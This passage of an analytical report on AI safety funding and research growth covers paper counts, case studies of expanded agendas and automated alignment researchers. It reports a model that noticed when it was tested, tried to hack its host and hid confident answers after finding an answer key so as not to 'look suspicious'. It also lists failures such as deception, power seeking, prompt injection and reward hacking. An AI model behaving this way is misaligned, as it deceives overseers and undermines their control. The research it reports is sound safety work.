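The omissions probably make growth look slower than it is. The 2022 version included fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 version includes more than 100. The compiler had evidently found more people who were already working on safety in 2016. If later versions keep adding people this way, the latest years are the most incomplete, and the true growth rate since 2022 is higher than 21%. Academic safety research has probably also grown faster than the new organisations, according to a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, by the same compiler.

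### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 count of conference papers produced very different results. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each of the 55,794 papers by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

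| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row covers only two of the three conferences because NeurIPS does not open until 6 December. If NeurIPS accepts 5,000 papers and the share of safety papers stays at 8.3%, it will add about 415, bringing the year's total to about 1,400, nearly twice that of 2025.

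Part of the growth in safety papers comes from the conferences accepting far more papers on every subject. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose 7.4-fold, because the total number of papers rose 1.85-fold and safety's share of them rose fourfold. If that share had stayed at 1.5%, there would have been about 187 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

The classification is reasonable but rough, because a title and abstract often don't show whether a paper about wrong answers belongs under safety or reliability. The instructions given to the model and its reasoning for each paper are public, so anyone can check the doubtful cases. The researchers also wanted to score how much each paper matters for the risk of human extinction, but found that language models judge this poorly and that even people disagree.

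A broader definition would produce a much larger count. ETO's *How we define AI safety*, from a research tracker at Georgetown University, includes any research meant to ensure that AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. Under that definition, a paper on why a medical-imaging system fails with another hospital's scanner would count as safety research. The two counts could also grow at different rates, so comparing figures between them makes little sense.

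### Why papers grew faster than the headcount

From 2022 to 2025, the headcount doubled while the number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744. Papers per counted person therefore rose almost eightfold, from 0.16 to 1.24, an increase probably too large to be explained by higher productivity alone.

Most of the extra papers came from people outside the known safety organisations. The same team searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the big AI companies, and had a language model check each match. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, 150 (16%) had such a connection, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The team estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

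Papers with a connection to a tracked organisation or funder make up roughly 15% of the increase between 2022 and 2026, or about 141 of the 951 additional papers. People with no tracked connection wrote the rest. This estimate assumes that about a third of the 48 papers in 2022, or about 16, had a tracked connection, which was the share across all the earlier years together. It also assumes that the 2026 papers whose text was missing resemble the others, which puts that year's number at about 157. Some of the people with no tracked connection may once have attended a safety fellowship, or read work by people who did, and the search would not detect that.

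The newcomers mostly chose topics close to ordinary machine learning, which fits Myers's finding that scientists tend to move to topics near their own. About 81% of all safety papers since 2019 fall under five topics: interpretability, alignment training, resistance to malicious inputs, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards. A machine-learning researcher can work on any of these with familiar methods. There are only 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on the theoretical foundations of agents and nine on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. If an agenda is close to ordinary machine learning, its funder can expect many researchers to join without a grant. If it is far from machine learning, the funder will probably have to pay for most of the growth.

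Relabelling is harder to measure. A researcher who used to present a training method as a way to make chatbots more helpful may now present it as alignment, and this could change how the paper is classified because the classifier uses only the title and abstract. Work can also stop being labelled as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and the number of preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became a standard method in the industry. Counting all of these papers would greatly exaggerate the growth of safety research, but excluding them would miss an agenda that developers adopted.

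Researchers at safety organisations have probably published more conference papers per head as well. In 2022, 16 papers from a field of 300 people would be one for every 19 people. If the field kept growing at 21% a year after 2025, it had about 726 people in 2026, and that year's 157 papers would be one for every five. This comparison is very loose, since many of the tracked papers come from universities and the headcount excludes university staff. Some of the fourfold rise may also reflect a move to conferences rather than more research, because many safety organisations used to publish mainly on blogs.

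AI assistance is probably a minor cause of the growth up to 2025. The safety share rose most, from 1.5% to 4.2%, between 2023 and 2024, when AI tools could do little research on their own. Everyone in machine learning can also use the same tools, which should increase the number of papers on all topics and leave safety's share about the same. AI assistance may matter much more for papers in 2026, especially if safety experiments are easier to automate than other research.

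### Counting papers and measuring progress

A count of papers gives the same weight to a method that a developer adopts as to one that nobody uses. If one team publishes a defence against harmful requests, a second breaks it and a third repairs it, the count rises by three, although models may be no safer. Such work can still be useful, because it exposes a faulty defence before anyone relies on it. But the number of papers does not show whether AI has become less dangerous, especially because AI's capabilities also grew in these years.

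*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude summarise those it confidently classed as safety research. The creator thought that most of the papers were "not substantive" and that academics mainly wrote them to build reputations and get jobs. This is weak evidence about the papers' quality, because the creator was a former financial trader who had been studying the field for about a month. The concern about incentives is still reasonable, since universities reward publications whether or not they reduce any risk.

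Both counts also leave out work that safety researchers value. Most blog posts and company reports are never submitted to conferences, and commenters on the database named several important collections that it lacked. The mismatch between paper counts and funders' judgement is clearest for AI control, which accounts for only nine of the 2,328 conference papers. Yet Coefficient Giving cites Redwood's pioneering work on control as a reason to give the lab more than $70 million. This is probably partly because the funder is betting heavily on a neglected agenda and partly because the conference count misses most of the agenda's output.

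A funder would learn more from a small sample of papers than from the total number published. It could pick 50 papers at random from each year, ask experienced researchers which ones changed what anyone does, and check whether other teams had reproduced the results. The researchers would disagree about many of the papers, but even a rough estimate would help. If 10% of 101 papers were useful in 2023 and 3% of 744 were useful in 2025, the number of useful papers would have about doubled, from 10 to 22, while the total rose about sevenfold.

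### Why the effect of the money is unknown

Funding, staff and papers all grew after 2023, but this does not show that funding caused the rest. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI risk a public subject, which attracted donors and researchers at the same time. Language models also became the main subject of machine learning, so many researchers would have studied their failures without money from safety funders. The large share of papers with no tracked connection fits this explanation.

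Growth in the field may also be causing growth in funding. Coefficient Giving says its rising totals partly reflect how many opportunities it is finding. If more good researchers enter the field for reasons unrelated to funding, funders will receive better proposals and give more. Funding and the number of papers would then rise together even if the grants had little effect on the number of papers.

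The papers of 2026 mostly reflect funding from 2025 or before. Abstracts for NeurIPS 2026 were due on 4 May, three months before Coefficient Giving committed its $352 million in August, and the deadlines for the year's other two conferences were earlier. A typical project also takes months before it can be written up. The effects of this year's billion dollars should therefore appear in 2027 at the earliest.

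Spending per paper is a poor measure of what safety funding has produced. Since 2019, 120 safety papers have credited Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, far more than have credited any other charitable funder. It committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone, or more than $4 million per paper. But that money also pays for training programmes, security work, computing power and research that has yet to appear, and authors don't always name their funders.

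Funders could find out more by comparing similar applicants who did and did not get money, as economists did with scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. The Alignment Project, for example, funded 60 of its 101 finalists. UK AISI could follow both groups for two years and compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. If the applicants who narrowly missed a grant published similar work anyway, the money had less effect than the winners' results suggest. With only 41 unsuccessful finalists, the comparison would detect large differences at best. To get a clearer answer, several funders could pool their data or choose by lottery among proposals that their reviewers rated equally. Two years is a long wait, however, for a funder deciding in 2026 which agendas to expand.

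## Four agendas that were expanded quickly

Funders who must decide before such data exist can still learn from agendas that have already expanded. Four of the best-known cases are sparse autoencoders, a month-long programme at Redwood Research, OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Resolution, which is the only one too new to have results.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Researchers first hoped each neuron would match one concept, but found that models spread each concept over many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field's techniques, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs, so a model can store far more concepts than it has neurons. Because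 each neuron is involved in many unrelated concepts, it is hard to interpret on its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the list of neuron activations, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The autoencoder learns the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

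‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features in f)

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂. The right-hand term penalises active features, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two. If the model stores concepts in mixed form, giving each concept its own feature should keep both penalties low. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

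The first widely noticed evidence came in October 2023, when Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They found thousands of features, most of which people could interpret, including one for God. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars then went into the field.

The method went from a toy model to a commercial one in about seven months. In May 2024, Anthropic published millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features from GPT-4, and in July Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. The expansion was fast mainly because the larger versions depended less on new ideas than on computing power and engineering, which the companies had plenty of. Google DeepMind used about 15% as much computing power on its autoencoders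 as it had used to train the mid-sized Gemma 2 model.

Some researchers had doubts from the start. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from December 2023, one participant welcomed the new results but thought that interpretability still explained too little of what models do to be useful. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that when researchers replace the activations at one point in a model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder's features therefore leave out a lot of what the model knows.

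Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed but replied that the conversion to computing power is difficult and that autoencoders could still be useful.

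The features were also less clear than they had first seemed. The feature for God might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported a more practical test of autoencoders. It compared them with a much simpler tool, the linear probe, at detecting harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. To make a basic probe, a researcher averages the model's activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and takes the difference as the "harmful" direction. The probe then measures how far a new request's activations lie in that direction. The probes did better than the autoencoders, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

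This was 17 months after Anthropic's results and ten months after the first commercial-scale version. The comparison was much cheaper than the expansion, since probes cost almost nothing to train and one task is enough to start with. If someone had run the comparison on a mid-sized open model in early 2024, the companies might have trained fewer autoencoders. But a poor result at that size might not have convinced people who expected the method to improve with scale.

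Nanda's team announced a wider change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and it now did much work outside mechanistic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team now grounds its research in proxy tasks that it can test on today's models, such as uncovering a secret that other researchers have trained a model to keep. If a method fails at that task, the team finds out within weeks.

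### The dispute over interpretability

Some critics think the whole agenda was a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blame a flawed assumption underlying the field.

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on interpretability until about 2023. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt says interpretability researchers often find one mechanism behind a behaviour and present it as the explanation, without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. He also thinks the field has lowered its goals without quite admitting it. Some of its leaders used to hope to translate entire models into code that people could read, and he now hears little about that.

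Greenblatt is most worried about Anthropic, where he thinks leaders have at times expected interpretability to solve most safety problems. He considers this very unlikely at the field's past rate of progress. If he is right, the other plans that Anthropic did not make may matter more than the money spent on the agenda. Shlegeris is less negative about the research itself. He now believes that interpretability may be worth doing, though for different reasons than the ones that first attracted Redwood.

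Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in April 2025. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and that it had to move fast because AI was advancing quickly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is 2028 or 2029, so the scan could arrive too late even if Amodei is right about the research.

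*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by an academic who works on the subject, argues that someone who thinks it is too early for deep theories of AI may reasonably work on something else, but should still hope that other people are trying. This is a good reason to keep some interpretability research in a funder's portfolio, but it does not establish how much. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, lists interpretable circuits and elegant internal patterns that researchers have found in *on optimism for interpretability*, but a list of discoveries does not answer the complaint that they explain too little.

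The strongest reply comes from what the tools now do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a long safety assessment with it. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used several interpretability methods in that assessment:

- A linear probe showed that the model internally registered that it was in a test between 8% and 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed this awareness, some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, so the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly too good.
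- A sparse autoencoder helped to investigate cases where the model tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe patterns were active at the time. When researchers blocked them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it also used those features to decide against risky actions.
- An activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English, caught something that the output would not have revealed. The tested model had come across an answer key by accident. According to the verbaliser, it gave the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious".

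A newer method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, has revived some of the original ambition. It finds the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to say a particular word. When the model is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replace that direction with the one for "China", the model answers with China's currency instead. This is fairly good evidence that the method has found a real step in the model's reasoning, at least for simple questions.

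By late 2026, interpretability had some practical use. But the evidence supports the agenda as a whole much better than it supports sparse autoencoders, the method that received so much money in 2023 and 2024. Two of the three tools in the Mythos assessment were not sparse autoencoders. The linear probe is far simpler, and the verbaliser is itself a network that nobody understands and that sometimes makes things up. Before Mythos, Greenblatt also argued that researchers testing a model for hidden flaws had needed only a shallow understanding of it, which weaker tools could probably have provided. A fair comparison would require giving one team the best interpretability tools and another team only simple ones, and checking which finds more problems in the same model.

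Sparse autoencoders took at most two and a half years to get from Anthropic's 2023 results to this safety assessment, compared with 4.75 years in the illustrative example, even though researchers found the method disappointing along the way. Anthropic was both the researcher and the developer, so it did not need to apply for a grant or persuade another company to adopt the tool.

### Redwood's winter programme

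Redwood tried to speed up interpretability by adding many junior researchers at once. Its evidence came from work on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Bob and Alice go to a store and Alice gives an apple to someone, the model predicts "Bob". Redwood's researchers located the parts of the network that do this and described each one's role.

They had also developed causal scrubbing, a way to check such explanations. A researcher states which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what they do. The algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If the behaviour gets much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but passing the test does not prove an explanation right.

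Redwood Research thought an automatic test of explanations made a large group practical. Before the test, people had lacked a clear standard of evidence for explanations, so Redwood had expected the work of many newcomers to be unreliable. With the test, a few senior people could review the results of dozens of participants. In terms of the earlier model of mentor growth, Redwood hoped the test would raise the number of juniors each mentor could supervise.

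In October 2022, Redwood called for participants in a programme that would run mainly in December and January. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people, whereas its own research team had about 15 at its peak. Participants needed no experience in interpretability, and Redwood would pay for their travel, housing and time. They would spend a week learning the tools and then do research in small groups. Someone who stayed for the minimum of a month would have about three weeks for research, so 30 to 50 people staying that long would do 90 to 150 weeks of research in total, or roughly two to three years of one person's work.

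Shlegeris wrote in the call that he expected the research to be worth its cost, but that there were strong reasons to be sceptical. Redwood therefore also counted on the programme to train people, help it find staff and give it practice in running large projects, because it thought a huge joint alignment project might be useful one day.

He also said the main weakness of the research was that his team had chosen behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. When Redwood's researchers tried a less convenient question, how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models.

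Redwood applied causal scrubbing to previously published explanations, and most scored poorly. Greenblatt remembers that he and his colleagues were already much more pessimistic before the programme began. During a week's break in December, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort, and he became more sceptical as he thought about it. On the podcast, both say that Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time working out how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would require.

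Critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that many of the participants' projects failed for lack of mentoring. They also estimated that Redwood had spent a quarter or more of its money on expanding before it had an agenda it was confident in. Both criticisms are plausible, but Redwood's own account suggests that the agenda was the bigger problem. With better mentors, the participants would mostly have produced better explanations of behaviours that were unusually easy to explain.

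The programme may still have been worthwhile as training, since its participants learned to run experiments on language models, but Redwood could have provided the same training on a more promising topic. It could also have waited two months, given three or four of its own researchers a random sample of behaviours to explain, and invited 40 people only if the results were good.

Redwood's next agenda, AI control, started with far fewer people, but Redwood got more from this small project than from the large one. Two or three researchers finished the first paper in about four months, and that work helped earn the grant of more than $70 million in 2026. Shlegeris thinks luck played a large part in how quickly they finished it, and a follow-up took about four times as long.

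### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The early evidence for their approach was encouraging but limited. In 2022, OpenAI researchers had shown that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. This suggested that AI could help people supervise stronger AI, although summaries are much easier to check than the work of a superintelligent system.

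OpenAI's broken promise was for 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly. If that computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 5% of the 2025 total.

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its best-known result, on weak-to-strong generalisation, five months after the team was announced. Its researchers could not study people supervising superhuman AI, so they used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, then trained GPT-4 on that model's answers, some of which were wrong. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor. With a change to the training that let it disagree with the supervisor when it was confident, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method recovered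 much less of GPT-4's ability when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

The experiment gave other researchers a cheap way to study a problem that had seemed to require future AI. An important limitation is that GPT-4 had probably learned most of these language tasks from human text, so the weak supervisor only had to bring out what GPT-4 already knew. A superhuman model may have to do things that appear in no human text.

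Shlegeris and Greenblatt consider this OpenAI paper similar in spirit to one that Redwood wrote at about the same time, on how to detect when an AI tampers with the measurements people use to check it. Greenblatt says Redwood's paper took much less time, though Shlegeris guesses that OpenAI's received about a thousand times as much attention. A large company's name can therefore help its research get recognized sooner, even when the research itself is no faster.

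The team lasted only ten months of its planned four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some of the team's work came out after the team ended, including the GPT-4 autoencoder and a model that finds mistakes in code. Leike joined Anthropic and continued the same line of research there.

This failure occurred even though the team had well-known leaders, a wealthy employer and results within months. The team depended on chips that other people in the company controlled and wanted for products. An outside funder could not have fixed this with a grant. In future negotiations with a company, a funder or government could ask for a fixed amount of computing power by fixed dates, so that a broken promise would at least be clear within months.

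### Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026, but the ideas behind it date back to 2018, when Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, published the proposal for debate. In their small experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a judge saw only six pixels, which the programs chose. The judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when the six pixels were random.

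Debate remained a small agenda for years, partly because language models were too weak to argue well. Researchers used people instead. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which pairs of people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to stop each one, and eventually got stuck on a problem called obfuscated arguments.

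In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater builds a long case containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can say only that something is wrong, and the dishonest debater replies that a real mistake would be easy to point out, so the judge may well believe the dishonest debater. The same thing could happen between two AI systems much smarter than the judge, because even they cannot check everything.

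In 2025, Irving and others proposed a modified form of debate that avoids the problem under certain mathematical assumptions. Irving still says that nobody has a good solution, and that the problem could affect any method in which AI helps to supervise stronger AI. Today's models also become much less accurate after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on current models may therefore miss the problems that matter most for superintelligence.

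Singular learning theory waited even longer. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe set it out in a 2009 book, and people began to apply it to alignment only in about 2022. It deals with a basic difficulty in the statistics of neural networks, which is that many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour. The central formula scores each kind of solution that a network might learn:

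F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ, the "learning coefficient", measures how complex the solution is. Learning favours solutions with a low F. With few examples, a simple solution can have a lower F even if it makes more errors. As n grows, nL grows much faster than log n, so a more complex and accurate solution eventually has the lower F. The theory therefore predicts that a network can change how it solves a problem quite suddenly during training. If researchers could see such changes coming, they might be able to steer the network away from dangerous ones.

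Timaeus has applied these ideas to models with billions of parameters. But the founders of Resolution admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, including theirs, has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

Resolution's founders give several reasons for putting these agendas into one large organisation. The ideas may fill each other's gaps: learning theory could show when to intervene in training, and debate could help to decide what to change. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only about six times in three years. A large organisation can also afford the strong security that AI companies may demand before they share their newest models. Each research director will choose their own topics and staff, to keep some of the advantages of small teams. Resolution is also betting on automated research, and its founders expect mathematical theory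 to help them check the results.

Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, about half the time assumed for the funding step in the earlier example. The founders' long track records probably helped, as with Tsimerman's 12-day approval.

The grant can pay for much more than salaries. If Resolution started with 20 people and grew steadily to 60 in two years, it would use about 80 years of staff time. Spending the full $160 million over that period would come to $2 million per year of staff time. The money must therefore last much longer than two years, or a large part of it must go on computing power. The founders plan to pay for a lot of AI use and some smaller experiments, but no large training runs.

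Hiring is likely to be slower than fundraising. Resolution would have to grow from 20 people by about 40% a year to reach 40 in two years, and double every year to reach 80. Anthropic's alignment science team and FAR.AI have grown at least that fast. But Resolution wants people who need little mentoring, and Irving said that UK AISI found talented juniors much easier to hire than senior researchers. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, which should help. When it announced the grant in July, it was still advertising for theorists, engineers and operations staff.

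The new organisation may also reduce support for the rest of the field. UK AISI's alignment team used to run the Alignment Project, and several of the team's members have left for Resolution. Irving describes the change as a pivot from field-building towards machines. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, but this probably won't replace a programme the size of the Alignment Project.

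The grant was about five months old in December 2026, so nobody can yet judge the research it pays for. The founders would count a convincing demonstration that alignment is hard as a success. So far, the case shows that a funder can move very quickly on agendas that others have kept going for years.

### What the cases have in common

The time between the first evidence and the expansion varied enormously:

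| Case | First evidence | Expansion | Months between | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 | Features were less clear and useful than they first looked |
| Redwood's programme | Autumn 2022 | December 2022 | About 2 | The method worked mainly on easy behaviours |
| Superalignment | June 2022 | July 2023 | 13 | OpenAI withheld computing power |
| Resolution | May 2018 (debate) | July 2026 | 98 | Unsolved theory and few senior researchers |

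Some of these dates are debatable. Debate had several encouraging results after 2018, for example, and a funder could reasonably have waited for those.

In all four cases, people could gather money or staff within months once someone powerful had decided to expand. The decision and the quality of the evidence behind it mattered more than gathering these resources. Both interpretability expansions began from unusually easy examples, a tiny model in one case and hand-picked behaviours in the other. Before paying for a large expansion, funders should ask for at least one test on an example the researchers did not choose, and for a comparison with the simplest method that might do the same job. A small team can often do both in a few months.

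The researchers have generally outlasted their projects. Redwood's researchers moved to AI control, Leike took his agenda to another company, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept working after it gave up its original goal. Money spent on good researchers is therefore less likely to be wasted than money spent on equipment or data for one method. But if a funder backs the wrong agenda, the team still loses the time it spent on that agenda before changing direction.

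These cases cannot show how often a fast expansion succeeds. All four are famous, and an agenda that grew quickly and then quietly failed would probably not be on the list. They also overlap, since two concern interpretability and OpenAI's team also worked on sparse autoencoders. Even if the four were independent and randomly sampled, two successes among them would give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 93%.

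## What automated researchers have achieved in alignment experiments

People did the research in all four of these cases. In 2026, two studies from the Anthropic Fellows programme tested whether AI agents could do some of it. Such an agent, which Anthropic calls an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposes a method for making a model safer, runs the experiment, analyses the result and decides what to try next. The agents scored much better than people in both studies, although the comparisons favoured the agents. Both studies also used problems where a computer could score every attempt.

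### Weak-to-strong supervision

In their April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues addressed weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied with GPT-2 and GPT-4. A strong model (the student) learns only from the answers of a weaker one (the teacher), some of which are wrong. A good training method brings out what the student already knows about the task instead of making it copy the teacher's mistakes.

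The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the same student's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct answers but reaches 65% with the teacher's, the PGR is 0.25.

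The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both models are tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

### Nine agents and five days

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, the code for the earlier methods and access to a server that scored its attempts. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse each other's code. After five more days, and 800 hours in total, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. In the invented example above, the student's accuracy would be 79.4%, compared with the 64.6% that the people achieved.

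Some of the agents' methods were very simple. In one, the student trained first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. This scored 0.68, about three times the human result. A stranger method, which kept only the examples where the teacher's answer matched the student's internal grouping of similar examples, scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues write that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers themselves had expected to fail. They also found it much quicker to understand and check the agents' methods than to devise such methods themselves.

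The agents' performance depended heavily on how the researchers set them up. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Detailed instructions also hurt performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a small experiment first and change their plans.

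The gap between the people's score of 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 exaggerates how much better the agents were at research. The two people tuned four known methods, while the agents could also invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, one-seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. With enough attempts, some methods will score well partly by luck, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

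### Results on other tasks and on a commercial model

To check for this, the researchers applied two of the best methods to new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. The code result was still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

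The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The Decoder treated this as the main limitation in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, and wrote in the headline that the results "vanished in production".

That headline is a bit too strong for a single trial. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, not 0.97. The method uses the student's own preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's answers is to be wrong. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many answers, and the researchers tried only one simple way of measuring them. Still, the trial shows that a high score on a small model is weak evidence that a developer can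 use the method. Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work on.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

The August study was designed to make such narrow methods less likely to win. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AARs ten problems that already had public benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring:

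| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
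| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. Four AI agents read the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five AARs, each running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

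1. The AAR reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it cannot change its reasoning afterwards to fit them.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The AAR trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used to train AI.
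5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The ban on copying stronger models matters because Opus 4.8 could otherwise have written thousands of well-behaved answers for the small model to imitate. That would have worked here, but it would not help with a model more capable than any available teacher.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The AARs knew their names but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

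gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, multiplying the n results and taking the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its score is zero. An AAR therefore could not get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

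The researchers held out one more benchmark for each failure and never mentioned it to the AARs. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

### How much the agents improved the models

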